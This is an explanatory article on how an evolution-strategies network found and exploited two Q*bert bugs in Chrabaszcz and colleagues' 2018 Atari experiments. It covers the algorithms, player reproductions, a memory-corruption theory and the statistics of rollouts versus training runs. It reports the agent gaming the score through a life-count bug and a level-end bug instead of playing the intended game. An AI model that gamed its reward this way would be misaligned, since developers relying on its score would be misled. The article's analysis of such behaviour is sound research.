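# The Q*bert scoring bug and outlier runs in evolution-strategies results on Atari

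## What are evolution strategies, and how were they tested on Atari games?

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of optimisation methods that go back to the 1970s. An evolution strategy starts with a list of numbers, makes many copies with a little random noise added to each, scores each copy, and moves the original list towards the copies that scored well. If the numbers are the weights of a neural network, this trains the network. Researchers call this neuroevolution, a term that also covers training networks with other evolutionary methods, such as genetic algorithms.

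In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) of the University of Freiburg used one of the simplest evolution strategies to train neural networks to play eight Atari 2600 games. One network found a bug in Q\*bert and used it to score nearly a million points, but only in 8 of its 30 test games. The results table lists the average over all 30 games, which was 263,242 points. How much we can learn from that average depends on how the games work as a test and on what the training procedure does with a high score.

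### Atari games as a test

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that turned old Atari games into a standard test for learning programs. It runs the original game code in Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that imitates the console's hardware). The learning program, usually called the agent, plays roughly as a person would, receiving the picture on the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and sending back a joystick action. There are 18 possible actions, made up of nine stick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The console dates from 1977 and has only 128 bytes of memory, so a modern computer can emulate it at up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with the normal 60, and an agent can play many games in an afternoon.

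Atari games were appealing as tests partly because commercial programmers had written them for people, long before anyone wanted to test AI on them, so researchers could not have designed them to favour their own methods. The games also contained any bugs the programmers had left in.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. According to the Farama Foundation's *Qbert* documentation page, the goal is to change every cube to a target colour by landing on it while avoiding the creatures on the pyramid. Six of the 18 actions are enough to play. A player who hops off the edge loses a life.

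Nobody tells the agent any of this. The software reads the score after each frame and passes on the change as a reward, and the total at the end of the game is the only measure of success. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned that a high score need not mean progress in AI, because in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human would consider the point of the game. Many reinforcement-learning systems also clip the rewards, replacing each with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign, so a large bonus counts the same as a single point.

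A game normally ends when the player loses the last life. Some games might never end that way (in Tennis, an agent can avoid serving), so the software lets researchers stop play after a set number of frames. This limit hardly matters in ordinary play, but it largely determines the score if an agent finds a way to keep earning points.

The emulator is also deterministic. Every game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produces the same result, so an agent could in principle do well by memorising one good sequence and ignoring the screen. The common remedy is the no-op start, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before taking control. Machado and colleagues considered this a weak remedy. The idle steps have no effect in Freeway, and in every game the emulator remains deterministic after them, so an agent may still be able to exploit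 bugs that require perfectly timed actions. Q\*bert was their example of a game with such bugs. They preferred sticky actions, where at every step the emulator has some chance, 25% in their experiments, of repeating the agent's previous action and ignoring the new one. The Freiburg group used no-op starts.

### Training runs and rollouts

In this literature, "run" can mean either a training run or a rollout, and readers need to distinguish the two to understand the Q\*bert result. A training run is one complete training of a network from one random start. A rollout is one test game played by a trained network whose weights stay fixed.

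Suppose someone trains a network on Q\*bert three times, each from a different random starting point. These training runs produce networks A, B and C. Each network then plays four test games, called rollouts, for a total of twelve. Network A scores 500 every time and B scores 700 every time, while C scores 200, 200, 200 and 9,400. C has the highest average, 2,500, but it scores lower than A and B in three of its four games.

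The twelve scores come from only three training runs, so they provide just three observations of how often this training method produces a network like C, and one of those is C itself. More rollouts of C would show more precisely how often it gets a very high score, but not whether further training runs would produce another network like it.

Training also requires playing an enormous number of games, but these are not rollouts in this sense, because the weights still change from one iteration to the next.

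### OpenAI ES

Until 2017, most people would have used reinforcement learning to train an Atari player. In reinforcement learning, the agent varies its actions, and the training algorithm uses backpropagation to make the rewarded actions more likely. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to find how each weight affected the output. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an evolution strategy could perform roughly as well. They trained networks on 51 Atari games, for about an hour per game on 720 processors, and compared the results with published scores for A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method of the time. Their networks did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

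In a companion post, *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), OpenAI's team described reinforcement learning as guessing and checking actions, and evolution strategies as guessing and checking parameters. Evolution strategies treat the whole process as a function that takes about a million weights and returns one number, the total reward, and they ignore everything in between. The team also advised readers not to take the word "evolution" too seriously, since the mathematics has very little to do with biology.

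Write $\theta_t$ for the network's weights at iteration $t$, $\sigma$ for the size of the noise, $\lambda$ for the number of offspring (the noisy variants) and $F$ for the score a set of weights gets in a game. One iteration of OpenAI ES, in the form in which Chrabaszcz and colleagues set it out, then goes like this:

1. Draw $\lambda/2$ noise vectors $\epsilon_i$ from a standard normal distribution, with one random number for each weight in the network.
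2. Use each vector twice, once added and once subtracted, to get the offspring $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$ and $\theta_t - \sigma\epsilon_i$. This is mirrored sampling, and it makes the estimate in step 4 less erratic.
3. Let every offspring play, and replace the $\lambda$ scores by their ranks $r_i$, scaled to run from 0 for the worst to just under 1 for the best.
4. Combine all the noise vectors, weighted by rank:

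$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\lambda} r_i\,\epsilon_i$$

5. Update the weights with a standard gradient-based optimiser: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \text{optimizer}(g)$.

In the sum, the noise vector has a negative sign for the member of each pair that had it subtracted, so the pair contributes the noise vector times the difference between the two ranks. If adding the noise led to a better game than subtracting it, the weights move in the direction of the noise, and they move further when the gap in rank is larger.

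The vector $g$ is an estimate of a gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. The raw game score has no usable gradient, because a tiny change in the weights either flips some action or changes nothing, and nobody can differentiate through the game's code. Salimans and colleagues therefore maximised something smoother, the average score over the whole cloud of noisy copies around $\theta$. That average does have a gradient:

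$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

The identity follows from the shape of the normal distribution. For any distribution $p$ of copies, the gradient of the average score equals the average of the score times the gradient of $\log p$. For a normal distribution centred on $\theta$, the gradient of $\log p$ at the copy $\theta + \sigma\epsilon$ is $\epsilon/\sigma$. Replacing the exact average with a sample of $\lambda$ offspring gives the formula in step 4, but with raw scores in place of ranks. When ranks are used, $g$ estimates the slope of a rank-based substitute for the average score rather than of the average score itself.

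Salimans and colleagues accepted that drawback because ranking removes the influence of outlier offspring and makes the search less likely to settle early on a mediocre solution. The top offspring gets the same rank whether it beats the runner-up by ten points or by a million.

At first, random noise often produced networks that pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, and when all the offspring behave alike there is nothing to select. Salimans and colleagues mostly fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from a fixed set of sample screens and makes an untrained network respond more to small changes in the picture. They also gave all processors the same table of random numbers. Each processor could then reconstruct the others' noise and had to send only its scores, so the method could run on more than a thousand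 processors. Finally, they capped the length of training games and adjusted the cap during training (to twice the current average length, for example), so that a few very long games would not leave the other processors idle.

### Canonical ES

The version that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested does not use a gradient. In this method, known as a $(\mu, \lambda)$-ES, the best $\mu$ of $\lambda$ offspring become the parents of the next network and the rest are discarded. Each iteration has four steps.

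1. Draw $\lambda$ separate noise vectors $\epsilon_i$, without mirroring.
2. Let each offspring $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$ play one game and record its score.
3. Sort the offspring by score, best first.
4. Move the weights by a weighted average of the noise of the top $\mu$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma\sum_{j=1}^{\mu} w_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\log(\mu+0.5)-\log(j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{\mu}\big[\log(\mu+0.5)-\log(k)\big]}$$

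The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and decrease logarithmically with rank. With $\mu = 50$, the value used for the main results, the best offspring gets about 8.2% of the total weight, the tenth about 3.4% and the fiftieth about 0.02%. The top ten together get about half.

In canonical ES, as in OpenAI ES, an extreme score affects the update only through its rank. For example, if canonical ES keeps two parents from six offspring, their weights are about 0.80 and 0.20. If the six score 300, 150, 900,000, 275, 0 and 150, the new network moves 80% of the way along the third offspring's noise and 20% of the way along the first's. The update would be the same if the third offspring had scored 301.

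The two methods do differ in how hard they pull towards a single winner. In OpenAI ES every offspring has a say, and with 798 of them the top one carries about a quarter of one per cent of the total rank weight. Canonical ES gives it more than thirty times that share. This cuts both ways, since each offspring plays only one game: a real discovery can spread quickly, and so can a lucky start. (The comparison is only of shares, because the optimiser in OpenAI ES rescales the step afterwards.)

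Evolution strategies of this type usually adjust the noise size $\sigma$ during training. Chrabaszcz and colleagues initially used a standard procedure to do this, but found that it hardly changed $\sigma$ because a training run allowed only a few thousand updates at most. They removed it, which made their method even simpler than the textbook version.

### The Freiburg experiment

The three researchers wanted to know whether OpenAI's results depended on its specialised algorithm. Salimans and colleagues had used a modern variant that amounts to a form of gradient ascent, plus a good deal of engineering. If an evolution strategy from the 1970s did as well on the same games, the success would be due to evolution strategies in general, and the many refinements specialists had developed since then would be worth trying too.

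Their canonical ES combined a 1970s method with two techniques from the OpenAI work, virtual batch normalisation and the shared table of random numbers. That seems fair, because they were comparing rules for updating the weights, and normalisation is part of the network while the table is part of the computing set-up. They left out the mirrored noise, the gradient-based optimiser and weight decay (a constant slight shrinking of the weights).

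OpenAI had released no code for the Atari experiments, so Chrabaszcz and colleagues had to rebuild OpenAI ES, with some help by email from Salimans. Their version, labelled "OpenAI ES (our)", scores roughly the same as the published one. The conference version of their paper attributes the remaining differences mainly to game length. Instead of copying OpenAI's moving cap, the group let every training game last up to 25,000 steps from the first iteration, which they believed steered the search towards networks that do well in long games. A high, fixed limit also helps an exploit that earns points for as long as play continues, whereas a cap tied to the average length would cut such a game short while most offspring were still dying early.

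They chose eight games of varying difficulty: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The network had about 1.7 million weights and was close to the one in DeepMind's well-known 2015 DQN system. Before the network received the screen images, the software merged neighbouring frames to remove flicker, converted the picture to greyscale, shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four pictures so that the network could detect motion. The network chose an action on every fourth frame (every third in Space Invaders) and held it in between. If a "step" is one such choice, as the description suggests, the 25,000-step limit comes to 100,000 frames, or nearly 28 minutes of play at normal speed.

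The network always took the action with the highest output, and the emulator was deterministic. The no-op start is therefore the only source of variation the group describes between two rollouts of the same network.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, so a big bonus counted in full towards an offspring's score and could lift it above rivals that had collected many small rewards. They saw this effect in the finished networks, which went after high-value targets, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. They also did not end a game when the player lost a life, because they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives.

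Each training run used 400 processors for 10 hours. One processor evaluated the current network, and the other 399 each handled two offspring per iteration, giving $\lambda = 798$. A thousand iterations at that size took about 800,000 games. The group labels these results "5 hours", because 800 processors with one offspring each would have needed about half the time. They also saved each network after 2 hours or a billion frames of training, whichever came first, and labelled that "1 hour", to match OpenAI's training budget.

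They tried six values of $\mu$, the number of parents, from 10 to 400, and found that the best value differed from game to game. They used 50 for the main comparison. They ran each setting three times per game, so Q\*bert had 18 training runs of canonical ES and three of the rebuilt OpenAI ES. Three runs per setting is few for a method whose results varied this much, but each run took 4,000 processor-hours.

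Each finished network then played 30 rollouts with no-op starts. For each game, the group ranked the three networks from each algorithm by average score and compared best with best, second with second and third with third. They used a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. At the "5 hours" mark, canonical ES was significantly ahead in 9 of the 24 pairings and behind in 7, and the group concluded that it was competitive with OpenAI's algorithm. But the test uses the 30 rollouts as its data, so a significant result establishes a difference between two particular networks. The comparison between the algorithms themselves still rests on only three training runs of each per game.

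## What did the agent do in Q*bert, and what causes the bug?

Networks trained with canonical ES exploited two faults in Q\*bert. In one, the bait loop, the agent repeatedly lures an enemy off the pyramid and collects points each time. In the other, the level-end bug, the agent finishes the first pyramid, but the game doesn't move on to the next one and the score keeps climbing. The level-end bug produced the score of nearly a million.

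### The rules on the Atari 2600

The Atari 2600 game is a reduced version of an arcade original. According to Arcade History's page on the cartridge, *Q\*bert (Model PB5360)*, the Atari pyramid has six rows of cubes instead of the arcade version's seven, and three of the arcade enemies are missing. A six-row pyramid has 21 cubes.

According to Atari's 1987 manual, *Q\*bert*, the player has four lives. On the early pyramids, landing on a cube once changes it to the target colour and earns 25 points. Later levels require two landings or change a cube back if Q\*bert lands on it again. When every cube has the right colour, the round ends, the player gets a 3,100-point bonus, and a new pyramid appears. The first pyramid's 21 cubes are therefore worth 525 points in total, and the bonus for finishing it is nearly six times that.

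The enemy that matters for both exploits is Coily, a snake that hatches from a purple ball at the bottom of the pyramid and chases Q\*bert. If Coily catches him, the player loses a life. The intended defence is a flying disc beside the pyramid, which carries Q\*bert back to the top. If he jumps onto it with Coily close behind, Coily follows him over the edge and falls, and the player earns 500 points. Q\*bert can also touch a green ball to freeze all the creatures for a few seconds.

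A player who hops off the pyramid loses a life but no points, and the next Q\*bert starts on the top cube. According to the manual, players earn an extra life for finishing the first five rounds and another for every four rounds after that. The manual doesn't mention extra lives for reaching a particular score.

### The bait loop

The agent collects some points at the start and then stops working on the level. It waits until Coily is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. Coily jumps after it and dies, which earns the agent points. Play continues, and the agent repeats this.

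Normally the agent would run out of lives after four such jumps, and Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter gave two different explanations of why it did not. In their February 2018 preprint, they wrote that the agent does lose a life, but that killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one. In the conference version that July, they described the behaviour as a known bug. For reasons they could not explain, the game does not count the jump as a lost life, so the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

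The later explanation is almost certainly right. Under the manual's rules, the agent could not have earned an extra life this way, because it had not finished even one round. Players had also described nearly the same trick. Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a catalogue of the game's tricks and faults, credits Tom E. Swingle with discovering that a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, does not lose a life. Repeating the jump can push the score past 100,000, where the counter rolls over, without moving on from the first pyramid. At 500 points per Coily, that takes about 200 jumps.

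The catalogue lists the Freiburg agent's version separately because the agent jumped off to the left, from the left-hand cube near the top. This may be the same fault on the other side of the pyramid, but nobody seems to have traced either version in the game's code. The trick was familiar to players. On 2 March 2018, AtariAge forum member FujiSkunk described the right-hand version in a thread started by mckafka99 (2018) about the Freiburg result, and reported that it worked every time.

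Journalists had only the preprint, so the extra-life explanation spread. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* quoted it directly. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* repeated it and added an error, describing the strategy as tempting Q\*bert to commit suicide. The agent controls Q\*bert and tempts Coily. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games* (2018) described the planned suicide as a way for the agent to progress through the game, but it actually kept the agent on the first pyramid.

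If each death had earned the agent a new life under the scoring rules, its strategy would have been odd but legal. But the game fails to count the death, so the strategy depends on a programming error.

### The level-end bug

In the second exploit, the agent starts by playing normally and changes all the cubes on the first pyramid. This should end the round, but the agent can still move. In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that it then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random, while the cubes blinked and the score rose quickly. In the 8 rollouts where this worked, the agent continued until the time limit ended the game.

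The conference version emphasizes what happens before the blinking starts more than the other version does. In it, Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent has to solve the first level in a specific sequence. They did not know why that sequence stopped the game from advancing, and neither version of the paper proposes a cause.

They published a video of the exploit, and retro-gaming enthusiasts studied it closely. One of them, Atariboy, described the agent's play in another AtariAge thread, started by LS650 (2018), and found it hard to believe that a program had learned it. The agent quickly lost three lives by jumping off the bottom row, finished the pyramid on its last life, and then hopped about on flashing cubes with no enemies present. The falls did not reduce the score or end a training game, so the agent had no scoring incentive to avoid them. They may simply have been a quick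 way back to the top cube.

It is unclear whether they also help to trigger the bug. In mckafka99's thread, carlsson suggested that finishing the level on the last life might corrupt something in memory. FujiSkunk, who remembered seeing the same bug years earlier, doubted that the number of lives mattered.

### Reproducing it on a console

Players began trying to reproduce the bug within days of the news. The first attempt in mckafka99's thread failed when a member called R.Cade could not keep moving after finishing a level. He wondered whether the fault was in the researchers' emulator.

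On 28 March 2018 a member called gsampson35 announced that someone had found the answer, and a few days later he explained how he had done it on his own console. The player follows the pattern of moves from the agent's video, pauses for a split second when the level ends, and then moves. From then on, Q\*bert can move only on the bottom two rows. He posted a video of himself doing it.

Atari Compendium gives more detail about the timing. Its entry on the bug lists a Glen Sampson, presumably the same person, among the contributors. If a player repeats the agent's moves without the slight pause before the first jump, a red Coily appears, the empty pyramid goes away, and the next round begins as usual. This happens with a real cartridge in a real console and in the Stella emulator. With the pause, the pyramid stays and the player can keep collecting points.

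According to the same entry, the player can climb above the bottom rows of the faulty pyramid only by jumping when the cube under Q\*bert is blue, and can end the fault by jumping onto the remaining disc, at the lower left. The disc carries Q\*bert to the top, a black Coily appears among garbled graphics, the round resets, and normal play resumes.

The bug occurs only if the player makes the right moves, finishes in the right place, waits for a fraction of a second, and then avoids the disc. Machado and colleagues warned about this kind of precisely timed bug.

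### Is the fault in the game or the emulator?

Many people first suspected the emulator. In the comments on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018), a reader called Tempest_2084 argued that an emulation error was the likelier cause because most enthusiasts had played the 2600 version extensively without seeing anything like it. Atariboy was also suspicious because he had seen Battlezone continue after his last life on one of the modern consoles that re-issue Atari games, with his tank immune to damage and the score still rising. The researchers' software was also based on an old version of the Stella emulator, probably from the 3.x series according to a forum member called stephena.

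The fault is in the game's own program, and the emulator reproduced it accurately, though these suspicions were reasonable in the first week of March. The player gsampson35 produced the fault on a real Atari 2600, which runs the cartridge's program directly, without an emulator. By July, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that the bug had since appeared on the original console, and they linked to a video without naming the player. Atari Compendium also found that the same moves have the same effect on a console and in Stella.

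Journalists also asked Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade original. He told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", but that he did not expect the arcade version to do the same. He also said he was not familiar with the port's code. Knight, in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, likewise reported that Davis felt he could not say much about any port. Davis therefore had no special knowledge of what caused the bug.

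Some accounts left out that limit. According to eTeknix's *AI Re-Invents Rules To Beat Classic Arcade Game Qbert*, Davis thought the glitch probably came from the combination of the emulation software and the AI. Neither the BBC nor Knight reports him blaming the emulator, and the console reproduction would have disproved that claim if he had made it. The agent played the 1980s Atari 2600 cartridge game in an emulator on modern computers, but the BBC called it "an updated version" and Knight called it a PC port.

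### A theory of the cause

In July 2020, more than two years later, a member called ChildOfCv revived LS650's thread with the most detailed explanation so far, a theory about how the program uses its memory.

The console had so little memory that programmers had to pack unrelated values side by side. According to ChildOfCv, the byte at address D0 (in hexadecimal, or base 16) holds the countdown for the end-of-level bonus. The bytes just before it list the horizontal positions the program uses to draw objects coming down the pyramid. The list leaves out the top row because objects always land on the second row. If it has one byte for each remaining row, as the theory seems to require, then rows 2 to 6 fill addresses CB to CF, and the program would write the position of anything in row 7 to the next address, D0.

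The pyramid has no row 7, so this should never happen. But ChildOfCv thought that another fault, already known to players, could put Coily there. Coily sometimes moves two squares at once, usually after the green ball has frozen him. The program controls his jumps with a counter that normally runs down from 14 to 0. When the counter reaches 7, the program checks where Q\*bert is and shifts Coily's target square one step towards him. When it reaches 0, Coily moves to the target. The program freezes Coily by setting the counter to a value above 14, which keeps him still.

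The trouble comes if the program freezes Coily after it has chosen a target but before he has moved. The counter then has to run down past 7 a second time, and the program shifts the target by another step, so Coily jumps two squares. At the end of a level the program also freezes Coily, by setting the counter to 32. The theory then goes like this:

1. Q\*bert finishes the pyramid on the bottom row, row 6, with Coily just above him in row 5. The counter has already passed 7, so Coily's target is in row 6.
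2. The level ends and the program sets the counter to 32.
3. The counter runs down past 7 again. Coily is still in row 5 and Q\*bert is still below him, so the program shifts the target one row further down, to row 7.
4. The counter reaches 0 and Coily moves to row 7, off the bottom of the pyramid.
5. The program now keeps writing Coily's horizontal position to D0, over the bonus countdown. The countdown never reaches zero, so the level never ends.

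The theory implies that the game awards the bonus as the countdown runs. If so, the theory would also explain the points, because the agent would be collecting the usual bonus for finishing a level, except that the game never stops awarding it. The random-looking jumps in the video would then earn no points themselves.

The theory fits several other observations. Coily vanishes because he is in a row the screen does not show. He stays there because the program has no vertical position for row 7 to compare with Q\*bert's, so it cannot choose a direction for him. His sound continues because the program plays it when it chooses a move, whether or not he then moves. FujiSkunk also wrote in 2018, long before anyone proposed this explanation, that Coily was always on the board when the fault occurred.

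This might also explain the split-second pause, because in step 3 Q\*bert has to be below Coily when the counter passes 7 for the second time, and a player who moved up too early could prevent that. This is only a guess, and ChildOfCv did not discuss the pause. ChildOfCv also did not explain in the post why Q\*bert can move only on the bottom two rows at first, why he can climb from a blue cube, or why a red Coily sometimes appears and ends the fault.

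ChildOfCv called the explanation "just a theory". They had not reproduced the bug on a system that would let them watch the memory. They asked anyone who had caught it happening for a saved copy of the game's state, but nobody replied in the thread.

There does not seem to be public confirmation elsewhere. realdmx's *RetroRE 6502* lists dozens of Atari 2600 games whose code enthusiasts have reconstructed, but Q\*bert is not on the list, which realdmx describes as incomplete. Fry's *distellamap* includes a picture of the Q\*bert code among its images of Atari programs, but he was interested in how the code looks and did not analyse the bug.

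The theory is plausible and specific, but nobody has checked it. A fairly easy test would be to trigger the bug in an emulator that displays memory and watch address D0. If ChildOfCv is right, the value there should keep returning to Coily's horizontal position, and blocking those writes should let the level end.

### Was the bug new?

The BBC reported that nobody had discovered the loophole before, and that no human player was believed to have found the agent's tricks. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* called the loophole a "never-before-seen bug". Business Insider went further and presented the result as an example of techniques that a human would never discover.

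This was wrong about the bait loop, and in the conference version Chrabaszcz and colleagues acknowledged that it was a known bug. They still described the level-end bug as previously unknown, which is harder to judge because at least two people remembered seeing that bug.

One was the member Mr SQL, who wrote in LS650's thread on 1 March 2018 that he had seen "this mode" once on real hardware and had not known how he triggered it. The other was FujiSkunk, who had seen it often enough to be sure it was a bug in the game rather than a random hardware glitch, though he could never reproduce it reliably. He would pull on the joystick while the game was adding the end-of-level bonus, so that he could move as soon as the next level began. Sometimes Q\*bert would jump off the bottom of the pyramid instead, and the next level would start in a completely different colour.

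Both men wrote after watching the agent's video or reading about it, and neither had a recording from the time, so the news could have influenced their memories. Mr SQL's single sentence is weak evidence. FujiSkunk's account is stronger because it contains details he is unlikely to have taken from the news. He linked the bug to moving the joystick during the bonus, and gsampson35's method, published a month later, also depends on moving just after the level ends. His habit of falling off the bottom makes sense if Q\*bert can reach only the bottom two rows. It is more likely than not that he had seen the same bug.

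But he said he always died before he could exploit the bug, and he did not think he had ever noticed the extra points. Other players in the same thread had played the game for years without encountering it. The Freiburg network seems to have been the first player to get a large score from the bug, and its video showed a sequence of moves that people could copy.

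## In how many runs did the exploit appear?

The level-end bug appeared in 8 of 30 rollouts of a single network, which came from one of the three canonical ES training runs in Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter's main results table. The rate of 8 in 30 measures how reliably this network could use the bug. The training method produced such a network in 1 of 3 runs. Writing "8 of 30 runs" would confuse the two rates, because it sounds as if somebody had trained 30 networks.

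### Rollouts of one network

In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that the network scored low in 22 of its 30 rollouts, although its weights were the same every time. They dropped that sentence from the conference version, so anyone who reads only that version has to guess from the large standard deviation that the network usually failed.

The count appears in one other place, *meta_pop*, a repository of code for the canonical ES experiments. There, liorfuks advises users who want to see the bug to rerun the saved network until it appears, and reports that it appeared in 8 of 30 evaluations. The account presumably belongs to Lior Fuks, who later published with Hutter, and the 30 evaluations are presumably the ones in the preprint. If so, the repository describes the same experiment as the preprint.

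The network managed the exploit in 8 of 30 runs, or 27%. The 95% exact confidence interval is about 12% to 46%, so the underlying rate might be anywhere from about one run in eight to nearly one in two. The interval excludes lower rates, at which 8 or more successes would have had less than a 2.5% chance, and higher rates, at which 8 or fewer would have had less than a 2.5% chance.

If the no-op start is the only thing that varies between rollouts, the network can play at most 31 different games, one for each number of idle actions from 0 to 30. Thirty random draws from 31 equally likely starts would hit only about 19 of them on average, so some of the 30 rollouts were probably exact repeats. In that case, anyone with the saved network could play each start once and replace the interval above with the true rate. Nobody seems to have published that rate.

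The group tested only the network that existed at the end of the 10 hours of training. The network from a few iterations earlier or later might have done better or worse.

### Training runs

These are all the Q\*bert scores that Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed for their own training runs. Each entry is the average of 30 rollouts, plus or minus the standard deviation:

| Algorithm | After "1 hour" | After "5 hours" |
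|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES, µ = 50 | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 |
| | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |
| OpenAI ES (our) | 8,275 ± 0 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| | 1,400 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| | 1,250 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The group sorted each column by score, so a row does not necessarily follow the same training run from one column to the next.

Only one entry shows the pattern expected from the level-end bug, a six-figure average with an even larger standard deviation. A few enormous scores among many small ones produce that pattern. We can rule out a near-million game for the other two canonical ES networks at "5 hours", because the 30 scores behind the average of 5,136.7 add up to only about 154,000, and the scores behind the average of 16,673.3 hardly vary.

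One in three is 33%, but the 95% exact interval runs from about 1% to 91%. The lower end is the rate $p$ at which three training runs would include at least one success only 2.5% of the time:

$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.008$$

The upper end, about 0.91, is the success rate at which three training runs would include at most one success 2.5% of the time. So the result is compatible with canonical ES finding the bug in anywhere from about one in a hundred training runs to about nine in ten.

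The rebuilt OpenAI ES found the exploit in none of three runs, which gives an interval from 0% to 71%. A difference of one run in three is no evidence that the algorithms differ in how often they find it. OpenAI's own Q\*bert score, 147.5 after an hour of training, adds little because it comes from a single training run.

The count also depends on training time. At the "1 hour" mark, all three canonical ES networks scored the same in every rollout, and none scored above 8,000. If the group had stopped there, the count would have been zero out of three.

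### The other 15 networks

The training runs with the other five values of µ produced 15 more Q\*bert networks, five times as many as in the main table. The group published these networks' scores only as points on a chart, so the individual averages cannot be read exactly.

The chart gives a rough limit on how often any network used the level-end bug. Its Q\*bert axis has a break, with labels up to 50,000 below it and from 200,000 to 300,000 above it. A network that used the bug in half of its rollouts would average about half a million, so if the chart includes every network, none of the 18 used it that often.

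A network that triggered the scoring bug less reliably would be harder to spot. One near-million game in 30 raises the average by only about 33,000, which would leave the network below the break. The bait loop could also put a network there, since luring 100 Coilys off the pyramid is worth 50,000 points. The group did not say which training run, or which value of µ, produced the bait loop. An average of 40,000 on the chart could therefore come from either exploit or from neither.

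If the network in the main table was the only one of the 18 to find the level-end bug, the rate per training run would be about 6%, with an interval from 0.1% to 27%. This estimate depends heavily on that condition, and pooling the settings also assumes that µ doesn't affect the chance of finding the bug. I would not quote the 6% without stating both assumptions.

### A repetition that left out Q\*bert

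Training more networks would narrow these intervals, and the Freiburg group trained more for a 2019 follow-up. *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, by Fuks, Awad and colleagues, tests a method that starts with short games and gradually lengthens them. As a baseline, they also trained canonical ES five times per game, with µ = 50 and the same 400 processors and 10 hours. They noted that OpenAI had published only one training run per game, which they thought made its scores potentially very noisy.

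But they dropped Q\*bert, kept the other seven games from 2018, and added Bank Heist and Phoenix, without explaining the choice. So the count for the level-end bug is still one run in three.

The repetition does show how much canonical ES normally varies between training runs. These are the average scores in the seven shared games, best first:

| Game | Chrabaszcz and colleagues, three training runs | Fuks and colleagues, five training runs |
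|---|---|---|
| Alien | 5,879; 5,331; 4,581 | 6,373; 4,581; 4,063; 3,926; 1,372 |
| Beam Rider | 1,591; 965; 704 | 1,975; 1,825; 908; 809; 778 |
| Breakout | 106; 80; 13 | 117; 89; 77; 25; 15 |
| Enduro | 87; 77; 69 | 122; 120; 97; 29; 25 |
| Pong | 21; 11; −10 | 21; 14; 12; 8; 0 |
| Seaquest | 2,850; 1,203; 947 | 3,128; 2,090; 1,896; 1,257; 1,200 |
| Space Invaders | 2,186; 1,685; 1,648 | 2,335; 2,227; 2,226; 2,019; 1,346 |

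The two sets broadly agree, and both vary a lot. In Breakout, the best of the five later training runs scored nearly eight times as much as the worst. The gaps between the best and second-best results are smaller. Leaving out Pong, where scores can be negative, the largest in the table is in Seaquest in 2018, where the best network scored about 2.4 times as much as the next. In Q\*bert, the best scored nearly 16 times as much as the next, a much larger gap than ordinary variation between training runs produces in any of the other games.

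Fuks and colleagues also found that the length of training games can determine which events a network encounters. After two hours, their new method did worse than canonical ES at Space Invaders because its training games had always ended before the mothership arrived, so the network never had a chance to shoot it. The level-end bug can only occur after the first pyramid is complete, so a short enough limit would hide it in the same way. The rate at which canonical ES finds the bug therefore depends partly on the 25,000-step limit.

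### Why one network gets two results

If only the no-op start differs between rollouts, it must also account for the split between 8 successes and 22 failures. For most Q\*bert networks, though, the number of idle actions made no difference to the score. Nine of the 12 entries in the Q\*bert table have a standard deviation of zero, so those networks got the same score in all 30 rollouts. The entry of 16,673.3 ± 6.2 is nearly as uniform. The group did not publish individual scores, but Q\*bert scores go up in steps of 25, and the average and standard deviation are consistent with 28 rollouts at 16,675 and two at 16,650. Scores this uniform also suggest that nothing else in the test was random. A network that gets the same score from every start may be doing something close to the memorising that Machado and colleagues warned about.

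The idle actions matter when they change the network's input at a critical moment. While the agent waits, the game's internal timers keep running, so an enemy may be at a slightly different point in its jump when the agent takes over. If two actions have almost equal outputs, a small change in the picture can switch the network from one to the other. The next pictures then differ more, and the rest of the game can change completely.

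The timing is also coarse, because the network makes only 15 decisions a second. If each idle action lasts one frame, the idle period also changes which frames the network receives and when it can act.

Such a shift usually does the player little harm, but the level-end bug requires a split-second pause after an exact sequence of moves. Acting one decision too early could therefore leave the player with an ordinary score instead of nearly a million.

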